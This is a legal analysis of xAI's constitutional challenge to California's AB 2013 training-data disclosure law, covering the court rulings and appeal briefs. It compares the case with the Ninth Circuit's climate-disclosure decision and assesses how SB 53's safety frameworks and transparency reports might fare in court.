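xAI's first position was that the law should face strict scrutiny. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that AB 2013 compelled speech on the basis of content and viewpoint. It added that the law would fail under any test, because consumers care about how a model performs and only competitors would study its datasets.

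Bernal applied the Ninth Circuit's broader definition of commercial speech, which covers information about an actual or potential transaction. He reasoned that the summaries would help the public decide whether to use xAI's model, or rely on its output, rather than a competitor's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his order.

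This is the more generous reading of the formula. A dataset's collection dates are not a term of any deal, so they count as commercial speech only if that category includes facts that help people choose a product. *Stolfi*, the 2025 decision on drug-price reports, supports that reading, and a trial judge in California had to follow the decision. Bernal's example was a user who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before trusting its answers about medicine. The example is sensible, but a summary that mentions only "public internet data" would not help that user much.

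xAI's main answer was that California had a political purpose. The company pointed to a legislative analysis that described data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," and argued that the state wanted to change what Grok says by exposing what it learned from. If that were right, the case would resemble *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which California had chosen politically charged categories for companies to address.

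Bernal replied that the quoted language came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator. He added that nothing in the statute requires developers to disclose information about bias or regulates a model's output. He accepted that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically slanted, but thought consumers were entitled to do that.

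The second reply is much stronger. A developer can answer all twelve questions without calling its data biased or fair. AB 587, the law in *X Corp.*, was different because it made companies state whether and how they defined hate speech. But concern about bias was not confined to one labor group. Supporters of AB 2013 cite a Senate committee analysis that lists helping to "identify and mitigate biases" among the benefits of transparency. According to Popular AI, California has also told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries help people see where a system's biases might come from.

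Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds that bias is often a technical defect. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will be wrong about weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. That is true, but legislators also worry about some political biases, so the state is safer relying on the text of the law.

xAI also argued that the exemptions for security, aviation and defense systems made the law content-based. Sokhansanj considers this weak because the exemptions depend on what a system is for and do not obviously favor any message.

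### Why he applied *Central Hudson*

Having classified the summaries as commercial speech, Bernal could have applied *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the required information factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which is everything *Zauderer* asks about the disclosure itself. He applied *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court had made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. (He attributed the argument for *Zauderer* to xAI, apparently by mistake, since the company wanted strict scrutiny.)

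Bernal relied on *Milavetz*, a 2010 case about debt-relief advertisements, in which the Supreme Court noted that it had once applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that was not inherently misleading. He thought a training-data summary was even further from the facts of *Zauderer*, so the stricter *Central Hudson* test fitted better.

That reasoning is doubtful. *In re R.M.J.* (1982), the earlier case described in *Milavetz*, concerned Missouri's restrictions on lawyers' advertisements, so it does not show which test governs a required disclosure. The Ninth Circuit had also held in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*, the phone-radiation case, that *Zauderer* applies even when the state is not trying to prevent deception. A trial judge must follow his circuit's precedent until the Supreme Court rejects it, even if he thinks the Court would disagree with it.

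The choice made little difference to the immediate result, but it gives xAI more to argue about as the case goes on.

### Why he saw a "distinct possibility" of success

xAI argued that the information had no evident value to consumers. Bernal, applying *Central Hudson*, found it hard to believe that *no* consumer could learn anything useful about a model from a description of its training data.

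But he left almost everything else open. He wrote that evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use for important decisions, or that the law requires more disclosure than transparency needs. He also noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and said that litigation "may reveal" whether California had a better one. Because he had too little information, he concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

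xAI has a good objection to this last step. Bernal acknowledged that *Central Hudson* puts the burden on the state, and under *Gonzales v. O Centro* that burden applies at the injunction stage too, yet he held the shortage of evidence against xAI. If he was unsure whether California's interest went beyond curiosity, or whether the law fitted that interest, the uncertainty should arguably have favored the company.

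California could argue that the law's usefulness is common sense, as the effect of advertising on electricity sales was in *Central Hudson*. That argument is stronger for the claim that training data affects a model's quality than for the claim that a summary of the data helps someone choose a model.

A more general summary burdens a developer less and is less likely to expose a secret, but it gives customers less information. xAI can therefore attack a detailed requirement as too burdensome and a vague one as useless. California needs to defend some level of detail in between, and neither the statute nor the attorney general had specified one when the case began.

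### Trade secrets and vagueness

xAI made three claims, one of them under the First Amendment. Another was that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that a takings claim depends heavily on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality. Sokhansanj observes that AB 2013's coverage of older systems helps xAI, because a company that trained a model in 2022 did not know that California would later require disclosures about its data.

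Bernal accepted that details about datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but he faulted xAI for "generalized, abstract pleading," according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a similar complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals." Describing a secret in court risks revealing it, but courts can seal evidence. xAI needed to identify at least one specific fact that the law would force it to publish and that competitors did not already know.

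The vagueness claim failed for similar reasons. xAI complained that the statute did not define "dataset," "data point" or "high-level summary." Bernal answered that the twelve topics gave "high-level summary" enough content and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. He also thought a list of topics could be clear without being complete. He postponed deciding whether "training" data differs from "development" data. xAI also asked whether it must describe systems it licenses from others, but Bernal declined to decide because xAI had not alleged that it licensed any. He described the challenge as as-applied, although xAI's motion also attacked the law as vague on its face.

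The vagueness claim weakens the trade-secret claim. If nobody can tell how much detail AB 2013 requires, it is hard to prove that compliance would reveal a secret.

### The briefs on appeal

xAI appealed in March. (It filed a separate suit against Colorado's AI law in April, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*.) In May it told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

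xAI argues that the summaries are not commercial speech because they do not propose a sale and the company has no economic motive to write them. It adds that they include the developer's reasons for using and cleaning its data, which it compares to the opinions protected in *X Corp.* It also distinguishes *Stolfi*, which concerned reports to a state agency, because AB 2013 makes a company publish a document itself.

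The argument from motive would exempt too much. In a brief joined by 28 scholars and civil-society groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that drug makers have no economic motive to list dangerous interactions, and food companies have none to report saturated fat. The comparison with *X Corp.* is also weak, because a developer that says it removed duplicate files to improve accuracy is giving a reason that few people outside the industry argue about.

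The distinction between filing and publishing is better, because Judge Koh drew it herself in *Stolfi*. But she used it to decide when strict scrutiny is the starting point, not which speech is commercial. Oregon also posts most of the filed drug reports online, so the public can read them too.

xAI goes further in the brief it filed at the Supreme Court in the Oregon case. There, xAI calls it a "category error" to apply *Central Hudson* to compelled speech at all, because the Supreme Court has used that test only for restrictions. If courts agreed, the middle level of scrutiny would disappear for disclosure laws. A required statement would either qualify for *Zauderer* or face strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit panel is not free to accept this, since earlier panels applied *Central Hudson* to the glyphosate warning and the drug-price reports.

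California filed its answer on July 15. Bonta called facts that help consumers choose between models "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state also claimed an "important governmental interest" in transparency. On trade secrets, California argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still had not named a secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that competitors could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

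xAI compares its datasets to the formula for Coca-Cola, and the law's supporters compare the summary to an ingredient label. The analogies are compatible, because Coca-Cola lists its ingredients on the label and keeps its recipe secret. A list of source types is closer to the label, while a list of every dataset, with its size and the date xAI began using it, would be closer to the recipe. The parties disagree about which list the statute could require.

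### The outside briefs

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) listed five organizations that planned to file briefs, all of them supporting California. The center is one of the five, and its list was not a survey of both sides.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wants the Ninth Circuit to correct Bernal and apply *Zauderer*. It relies on *CTIA* and on the Supreme Court's citation of *Zauderer* in *Moody*. That citation offers modest support, because the Court was not discussing whether the test extends beyond deception. The group makes a more useful point when it says that xAI no longer argues in its brief that the summaries are nonfactual or controversial. If the panel applies *Zauderer*, xAI may have little left to argue except the burden of disclosure.

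The group also tries to establish the interests that Bernal found unproven. It argues that financial advisers may need to know whether a tool's training data included confidential market information, and that hospitals and other businesses may face liability over privacy or copyright. These examples are persuasive because they involve customers making a purchase, but the group's argument about child safety is weaker. Researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in several well-known training datasets, but AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose whether their data contains such images. A summary would help only if it named one of those datasets, which a developer that describes its data in broad groups would not do.

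The Knight First Amendment Institute asks for relaxed review of any law that promotes the flow of accurate information about commercial products. On its *xAI v. Bonta* page (2026), it says such laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens." The reference to citizens could hurt California, because the more a disclosure serves public debate instead of a purchase, the easier it is to argue that it is not commercial speech. The Knight Institute asked the court to affirm only on the First Amendment claim.

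CAIDP filed jointly with the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers. They argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. Undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material or "benchmark contamination," according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means a model has seen test questions during training, so its scores overstate its ability. Buyers therefore have a reason to care about datasets, contrary to xAI's claim that consumers should look only at performance.

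CAIDP also says that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot check whether a developer has done it. This argument would connect AB 2013 to the purposes of the safety-disclosure laws. But on this point the twelve topics cover only whether and why a developer cleaned its data, so a developer could comply without mentioning weapons.

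### The argument of November 18

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reported that Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the trial court case until it does, but developers must still post their summaries.

Forrest asked the question xAI most wanted a judge to ask. California can point to the limits in *Stolfi*, but AB 2013's open-ended list of topics makes the question harder to answer. The state would have a stronger case if it told the court that developers can comply by addressing the twelve topics in general terms.

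### What each possible ruling would mean

The panel could affirm most narrowly by holding that xAI offered too little evidence for an injunction. Appeals courts give some deference to a trial judge's decision to deny an injunction, though they decide questions of law for themselves. The panel could agree that xAI described no specific secret and no specific burden, and send the case back for fact-finding without choosing between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. If it did so in an unpublished decision, the ruling would not bind later panels. The ruling would mainly show developers challenging SB 53 that they need detailed evidence.

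The panel could also find that Bernal put the burden on the wrong party and tell him to reconsider. xAI would count that as a victory, but the panel would not have ruled AB 2013 unconstitutional. The decision would matter a good deal for later cases, because states would have to gather evidence for a disclosure law before anyone sued.

A published ruling that *Zauderer* applies would help states most. It would confirm *CTIA* and extend the lenient test from notices at a shop counter to a freestanding document on a company's website. California could then defend the factual disclosures SB 53 requires, such as a model's release date, without proving that they prevent harm. A developer could still argue that a risk assessment is not purely factual. xAI accepts, in a footnote to its Supreme Court brief, that "health and safety warnings" may fall under *Zauderer* because of their long history.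 California could quote that concession in a case about SB 53, although a safety framework is much longer and less definite than a warning.

A ruling under *Central Hudson* could set one of two different precedents. The panel might hold that AB 2013 probably survives even this stricter test, and so not decide whether *Zauderer* applies. The court did this in *Stolfi*, and doing it again would leave states free to argue for the more lenient *Zauderer* test in later cases. Or the panel might hold that *Central Hudson* is the correct test whenever a disclosure does not prevent deception. This is less likely because it would conflict with *CTIA*, which a three-judge panel generally cannot overrule.

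If *Central Hudson* became the usual test, AI transparency laws could survive, but defending them would take longer and cost more. Transformer reports that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue and could delay legislation. A developer challenging SB 53 could demand evidence that publishing information on each required topic helps prevent a catastrophe.

A ruling for strict scrutiny would do the most damage, though its reach would depend on the reasoning. The panel might object only to the two topics that cover purposes. Bernal could then consider an injunction against those topics alone, and the factual questions would remain. The panel might instead hold more broadly that a document is commercial speech only if it accompanies an advertisement or a sale. That would put SB 53's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports at serious legal risk,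 along with many disclosure duties outside AI. To reach that holding, the panel would first have to distinguish *Stolfi*, probably on the ground that drug companies file their reports with a state agency. The resulting rule would be odd, because a state could still collect the same summary and post it on its own website.

Supporters of the law think a broad defeat is unlikely. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that the courts would probably lean toward California. He advocates for that side, but Ninth Circuit precedent supports his prediction. *Stolfi* favors the state on commercial speech, and *CTIA* favors it on *Zauderer*.

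xAI could instead win on trade secrets or vagueness. Either ruling could block AB 2013 while posing less danger to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which let developers redact trade secrets.

The panel's ruling on commercial speech may not last if the Supreme Court takes *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, because Bernal relied heavily on it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that California would still have two older cases, *CTIA* and the San Francisco soda case. Those decisions would preserve *Zauderer*'s application to health and safety. They would be less help in showing that a training-data summary is commercial speech, because *CTIA* concerned a notice to people buying phones and the soda case concerned a warning on advertisements.

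## Climate-risk reports as the closest comparison

On November 9, 2026, nine days before the argument in xAI's appeal, a different Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California laws that require large companies to report on climate change. The panel let the state keep collecting figures on companies' own greenhouse gas emissions. But it found that the state probably cannot require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish reports on how climate change threatens their finances, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

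*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* is the closest precedent so far for the AI safety laws. In both a climate-risk report and an AI risk assessment, a company must describe a danger that may never occur and say what it is doing about it. The judges in xAI's case and any trial judge in California who hears a challenge to SB 53 must follow the decision unless the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court overturns it.

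### What the two climate laws require

Governor Newsom signed both laws in October 2023. Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, an estimated 1,971 of them. They must report three kinds of emissions every year:

- **Scope 1:** emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the fuel it burns.
- **Scope 2:** emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys.
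- **Scope 3:** other indirect emissions, including those from purchased goods, employees' commutes and customers' use of its products.

Companies must calculate the figures under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an established accounting standard, and have an outside party check them. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reporting was to begin in 2027.

Senate Bill 261 (SB 261) applies to an estimated 2,675 companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Every two years, each must post a report on its website about its climate-related financial risks and the measures it has adopted to address them. The report must follow the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which cover how a company oversees climate risk, how the risk affects its strategy, how it identifies and manages the risk, and what metrics and targets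 it uses. An AI developer's safety framework addresses many of the same topics for catastrophic risk.

### Why the panel separated figures from risk reports

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, held that Scope 1 and 2 figures are commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and bear on investment. She wrote that they "function like product warnings in capital markets," since high emissions may signal lower returns. The law also did not require companies to accept blame for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. *Stolfi*, the drug-price case, concerned information about particular products on sale, but Nguyen's reasoning also covers information about a whole company if investors have a use for it.

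The panel then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test governed, as the court had done in *Stolfi*. It accepted California's interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, and credited studies that found reductions of about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. It rejected the challengers' argument that the state should have covered only public companies or made its own estimates.

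California also said it wanted to prevent misleading environmental claims. The panel rejected that interest because the evidence did not show that companies routinely mislead people when discussing climate change, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

Scope 3 figures concern the conduct of other businesses, which Nguyen considered too remote from a company's own operations and from investment for the figures to count as commercial speech. The requirement therefore faced strict scrutiny. A company would have to gather data from its suppliers and contractors or rely on industry averages, and the panel thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling disclosure when the state could use voluntary reporting or its own estimates. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

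The majority said SB 261 makes companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question." They must predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their business plans. The panel held that the required disclosures were noncommercial speech and that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. It reasoned that California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

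The panel had good reason to call these reports predictive, but its view that they are also value judgments is more doubtful. A company following the TCFD recommendations reports the "actual and potential impacts" of climate risks on its business, and it can do so without saying how anyone ought to respond to climate change.

Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. WilmerHale thought further review was likely and said the usual deadline to request a rehearing was around November 23. The panel ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so the trial court must still decide whether the laws are unconstitutional. It must also decide whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 provision. If it can't, California will probably lose the Scope 1 and 2 requirements too.

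### Why the trial judge had upheld both laws

In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright of the federal trial court in Los Angeles had refused to block either law. He explained why in the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

Wright found that both laws regulated commercial speech. One of the *Bolger* factors is whether speech refers to a particular product, and California did not claim that the reports did. But Wright thought the reports worked like advertisements, because many companies already volunteered similar information to attract investors and customers. More than 400 companies in the S&P 500 had set targets for reducing emissions. Only U-Haul's parent company gave evidence of its own burden. Its chairman said that complying with the two laws would cost at least $3 million a year. Wright noted that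 the company's website promoted its climate strategy.

Wright applied *Zauderer* to SB 253, reasoning that emissions figures are factual because recognized methods exist for calculating them. The challengers objected that Scope 2 and 3 figures would misleadingly present other firms' emissions as the company's own and would leave out emissions it had helped to avoid. Wright answered that the law did not make a company take responsibility for its suppliers' emissions, and that the company could also publish the emissions it had helped to avoid. He also did not think that reporting a number meant taking a side on climate policy.

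Wright did not apply *Zauderer* to SB 261 because he viewed a company's assessment of how future events will affect it as a judgment. California had argued that a company that does not evaluate climate risk could say so. Wright replied that this option did not turn the other companies' opinions into facts. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, but still found that the law served substantial government interests, according to Courthouse News Service.

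| Required disclosure | Trial court, August 2025 | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial speech; *Zauderer*; not blocked | Commercial speech; intermediate scrutiny; not blocked |
| Scope 3 emissions | Commercial speech; *Zauderer*; not blocked | Noncommercial speech; strict scrutiny; probably invalid |
| Climate-risk reports | Commercial speech; intermediate scrutiny; not blocked | Noncommercial speech; strict scrutiny; probably invalid |

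Both courts thought that a risk report contains more than facts. They disagreed about whether a company's judgments about its own business are still commercial speech, and that disagreement decided the outcome for SB 261. California could therefore lose a challenge to SB 53's risk-assessment requirement before the court reached *Zauderer*.

### What the unexplained order of 2025 could show

The challengers asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend both laws during the appeal. On November 18, 2025, the court granted the request for SB 261 and denied it for SB 253 in a two-sentence order that gave no reasons. The injunction protected members of the business groups that had sued, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation*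 (2025) reported that the challengers then withdrew an emergency application to the Supreme Court.

SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026, only six weeks after the order, while the first SB 253 reports were not due until August, a date the state later moved to November. Mondaq's *California's Climate Disclosure Laws* suggested that the longer lead time might explain why the court left SB 253 alone. The judges could have doubted both laws but considered only SB 261 urgent, so the order does not necessarily mean that states may demand numbers but not narratives.

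The later decision supports that caution. The order was consistent with the eventual result for SB 261, but it did not indicate that the court would also find part of SB 253 probably unconstitutional. Any emergency order on the New York or Illinois AI laws would need the same care, because the duties in those laws do not all begin on the same date.

At oral argument on January 9, 2026, the judges repeatedly asked about the burden of Scope 3 reporting, according to Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*. King & Spalding reported that Judge Nguyen asked whether California was defending the laws as regulations of conduct that only incidentally affected speech. That defense would have been difficult because the laws require companies to report emissions but do not limit them.

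The parties also disagreed about what transaction the reports concerned. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that California pointed to investment and to how lenders and insurers price risk. The challengers replied that SB 261 identified no product and required companies to post reports whether or not anyone invested in them, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*.

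The panel accepted California's theory for Scope 1 and 2 figures but not for risk reports. That distinction is hard to justify by investors' needs alone, because an investor pricing climate risk would surely want a company's account of its exposure at least as much as its emissions total. The kind of statement SB 261 requires better explains the result, so the decision threatens requirements that AI developers publish forecasts more than requirements that they publish test results.

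### Where AI risk reports are closer to a product

Wright rejected California's claim that the emissions law helped consumers because the state's evidence concerned carbon labels on individual products, while climate reports describe whole companies. A company with large total emissions might still sell low-emission products. An AI transparency report avoids this problem because it covers a single model, which customers can choose over a competitor's.

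Another difference is that SB 261 covers what climate change might do to the reporting company, whereas SB 53 covers what a developer's model might do to other people. A statement that a product could injure someone looks more like a traditional safety warning than does a forecast of how future carbon taxes might affect profits. Developers also hold much of the evidence because they run the tests and build the safeguards, just as manufacturers hold their own Scope 1 data.

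But a product warning usually protects the person who buys or uses the product, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would be other people. A retailer that uses a model to answer customers' questions may not care whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would have more reason to care if the danger might lead the developer to withdraw the model or restrict its use.

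A developer would also cite the Scope 3 ruling, since many catastrophic risks depend on what other people do with a model. California could respond that Scope 3 reporting requires a company to collect or estimate other firms' data, while an AI developer examines its own model. That response works well for a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but less well for a prediction that criminals will use the model to do so.

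The documents that cover more than one product are harder to defend on this basis. A safety framework sets out policies for the whole company, and the summaries of internal-use risk may concern models that no customer can buy. The investor theory that succeeded for the Scope 1 and 2 figures might fit these documents better than a theory based on sales to users.

### Where AI risk reports require more judgment

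The Greenhouse Gas Protocol gives companies a method for counting emissions. Even the climate-risk reports followed a familiar outline, which more than 71 percent of companies in one 2022 survey used for their climate reporting. AI developers have no comparably settled method for estimating the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A company assessing flood or wildfire risk can also study past losses, while AI developers have no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

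SB 53 leaves more of the content to the developer than SB 261 leaves to the company. This may help the state, because the panel objected in part that SB 261 made companies express contested judgments within a state-prescribed framework. But California said that a company could satisfy SB 261 by stating that it does not evaluate climate risk. A large AI developer has no such option, because SB 53 requires it to adopt a framework and follow it.

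California could also argue that AI risk is less politically contested than climate policy. Whether a model can give expert-level help with a chemical weapon is mainly a technical question, and a developer can answer it without supporting any legislation. This argument would help with the panel's concern about policy opinions, but not with its concern about predictions.

A state would also find it harder to gather evidence for an AI disclosure law. California could cite measured reductions in emissions, but no study could measure how many AI catastrophes a disclosure law has prevented. A state could instead study whether developers test more thoroughly or add safeguards once they have to publish. If it also argued that the law corrects exaggerated safety claims, it would need evidence that AI companies make them, given how the panel treated the similar argument about environmental advertising.

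Under strict scrutiny, a developer could use the panel's point about regulating emissions directly to argue that California should restrict dangerous models instead of making companies write about them. This argument can succeed even though such restrictions would probably burden developers more than a report does. Courts applying strict scrutiny consider whether the state could achieve its goal with less interference with speech, and a more expensive rule may interfere with speech less.

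### The comparison with securities disclosure

Public companies describe the risks to their business in securities filings, including risks from future laws and lawsuits. California argued that such filings have historically received little or no First Amendment scrutiny and that its climate laws should be treated the same way. The argument has some support in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), in which the Supreme Court listed "the exchange of information about securities" among the communications that governments may regulate without offending the First Amendment.

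Wright rejected the comparison for two reasons. California wanted to reduce emissions as well as inform investors, which made its laws resemble the conflict-minerals rule. The laws also applied to companies that do not sell securities to the public. By one estimate, 23 percent of the companies covered by SB 253 and 27 percent of those covered by SB 261 were private. Wright quoted the D.C. Circuit's warning in the conflict-minerals litigation against regulating protected speech under "the guise of securities laws."

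The point about private companies is the stronger one. Securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to tell investors what they need to know before they decide whether to buy. A private company that only sells goods in California is not asking the public to invest, so this reason for requiring disclosure does not apply to it. California's mixed motives matter less, since a government can require information for investors and also hope that publicity will improve a company's conduct.

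California's supporters relied on investors' demand for the reports. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2025) argued that large investors need standardized assessments of climate risk and that the legislature had adopted standards designed by businesses themselves. Wright had reasoned similarly when he classified the reports as commercial speech. He thought SB 261's requirements differed in degree but not "in kind" from the risk disclosures that many companies already make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

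The Ninth Circuit's decision offers no good answer to that point. If predictions about legislation and lawsuits make a climate report noncommercial, a challenger could say the same of the risk section in an ordinary annual report. A court could protect securities filings by stressing that they accompany the sale of shares, but it would then be relying more on the transaction than on the difference between facts and predictions.

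SB 53 is less like securities law than SB 261 is. It applies whether or not a developer sells shares, and it concerns harm to the public instead of financial losses to the company. California is therefore unlikely to persuade a court that SB 53 is exempt from First Amendment review.

The comparison is more useful when limited to facts that could affect an AI developer's value. The panel treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they could inform investment, and it did not require California to exempt private companies. A failed safety test or the theft of a model's weights could also affect a developer's value, by exposing it to lawsuits or forcing it to withdraw a product. California could therefore defend a duty to disclose such facts on the ground that they help investors as well as customers, but it would need evidence that investors use the information.

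## Applying the tests to published frameworks, risk assessments and transparency reports

In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit blocked some climate reporting duties and left others in force, and a court reviewing SB 53 would probably divide that law the same way. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code contains the publication duties, a ban on false statements and a duty to follow one's own framework. Because the law is severable, California has to defend each provision separately. The estimates below assume that a court in California follows *Sanchez*.

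| Provision | Likely test | California's prospects | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Intermediate scrutiny, or *Zauderer* | Good | Little connection to preventing catastrophes |
| Safety framework | Disputed; intermediate or strict scrutiny | Uncertain | A developer must publicly justify changes |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Intermediate scrutiny for test results; probably strict scrutiny for forecasts | Good for results, poor for forecasts | "Results" could include a prediction |
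| Ban on false statements | None for deceptive marketing; strict scrutiny for public debate | Good for marketing and claims of compliance | Covers honest but unreasonable opinions |
| Duty to follow the framework | Ordinary review of a conduct rule | Good | Frameworks can be ambiguous |

### The basic transparency report

California requires every frontier developer to state seven routine facts when it releases a model, such as the languages the model supports. A developer's best argument against this requirement is that these facts have little to do with preventing catastrophes. Publishing a model's supported languages, for example, does not protect anyone from a biological weapon. If a court applied *Central Hudson* and considered only the state's interest in preventing catastrophes, California would struggle to show that disclosing such a detail directly advances that interest.

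California should defend these items as information for customers. Judge Bernal accepted that consumers could learn something from a summary of xAI's training data, and a model's intended uses and restrictions are more obviously useful to a customer than the dates its developer collected data. The burden is also small, since a developer can put the facts in a model card it would publish anyway.

xAI would object that the report does not accompany an advertisement or a sale. But the duty arises only when a developer deploys a model, which the text reproduced by AGORA defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The report therefore appears when people are deciding whether to use the product. The definition doesn't require anyone to pay, so a developer that gave its model away could argue that there was no transaction. A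 court would probably reject this, because a license sets terms of use even when the price is zero.

A Ninth Circuit panel would probably uphold the basic report requirement under intermediate scrutiny, as the circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price reporting requirement, without deciding whether *Zauderer* applies. New York and Illinois require the same seven facts. In New York, Second Circuit precedent more directly supports applying *Zauderer*.

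### Whether a required framework is an existing policy

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit said that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech. California would like to describe safety frameworks that way. But SB 53 requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a policy on catastrophic risk that covers ten listed topics. A developer could argue that a policy the state ordered it to adopt is not an existing policy.

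The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so a developer whose framework predates the law would have trouble claiming that California made it form the views in that framework. This argument is incomplete, because the developer can no longer lawfully abandon its framework, and it does not apply to a company that never had one.

California's better reply is to separate the duty to have safety procedures from the duty to publish them. Testing a model and securing its weights are conduct. If the state may require a company to adopt procedures for both, the company will already have those procedures when it has to describe them.

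A developer would answer that, by this reasoning, California could have escaped the ruling in *X Corp.* by ordering social media companies to adopt a definition of hate speech and then making them disclose it. But a state generally cannot impose such a definition, because it determines which lawful posts a platform will carry. A procedure for checking whether a model can help someone make nerve gas mainly governs how a company builds and guards a product, so a state has a stronger case for requiring one. This distinction seems right, but it makes the duty to publish depend on the state's power to require the procedures. Some mitigations also change the text a model produces, for instance by training it to refuse certain questions, and a developer could claim that the First Amendment protects that text.

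Letting developers write their own frameworks gives California only limited help in defending its law. Courts blocked a law that required online businesses to write their own reports on risks to children, and a Colorado law that let platforms write their own warnings about social media. A company that writes its own document does not have to recite the state's opinion, but it still has to speak on a subject the state chose. Authorship also weakens the state's defense because the more freedom a developer has over the content, the less the framework resembles a standard factual disclosure such as an emissions total.

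### The ten topics and the duty to justify changes

The listed topics vary in how much judgment they require. A developer can describe its security for model weights, its use of outside assessors and its plan for responding to incidents much as it would describe any other internal procedure. It needs more judgment to set thresholds, which involves deciding which capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk," and to decide whether its mitigations are adequate.

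Akerman considers the Illinois framework requirement factual because it covers internal processes, not ideological positions. That is a fair description of most of the topics, but the firm wrote before *Sanchez*, in which the panel objected to compelled predictions as well as compelled policy positions.

California's wording reduces the problem. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a developer that uses no outside assessors can apparently say so. The first topic is incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices, and a developer that thinks a standard is misguided could explain why it doesn't follow that standard.

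New York's version gives developers less leeway than California's. The New York State Senate text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which seems to imply that the developer does something about all ten. The extra detail also increases the burden on developers and the amount they will want to redact. But New York would defend its stricter wording under more favorable precedent than California has. Illinois uses California's wording, but the Seventh Circuit has said less about these questions than the Second or Ninth Circuit.

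The most vulnerable part of the framework provision is the requirement to publish "a justification" within 30 days of a material change. A company that has weakened its policy must defend the decision in public, when it might prefer to say nothing. California can cite *Stolfi* and the Fifth Circuit's decision on share buybacks, which both concerned a company's reasons. In *Stolfi*, a drug company could satisfy Oregon by naming, in a few words, the factors behind a price increase. But "justification" suggests more than "factors" because it implies that the reasons ought to be good.

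The state could reduce the risk by accepting a short factual explanation, such as "We replaced this test because our models now score close to the maximum." This would give outsiders something to check without requiring the developer to argue for its decision. If a court rejected that reading of the law, it could strike down the justification requirement and leave in place the duty to publish the revised framework.

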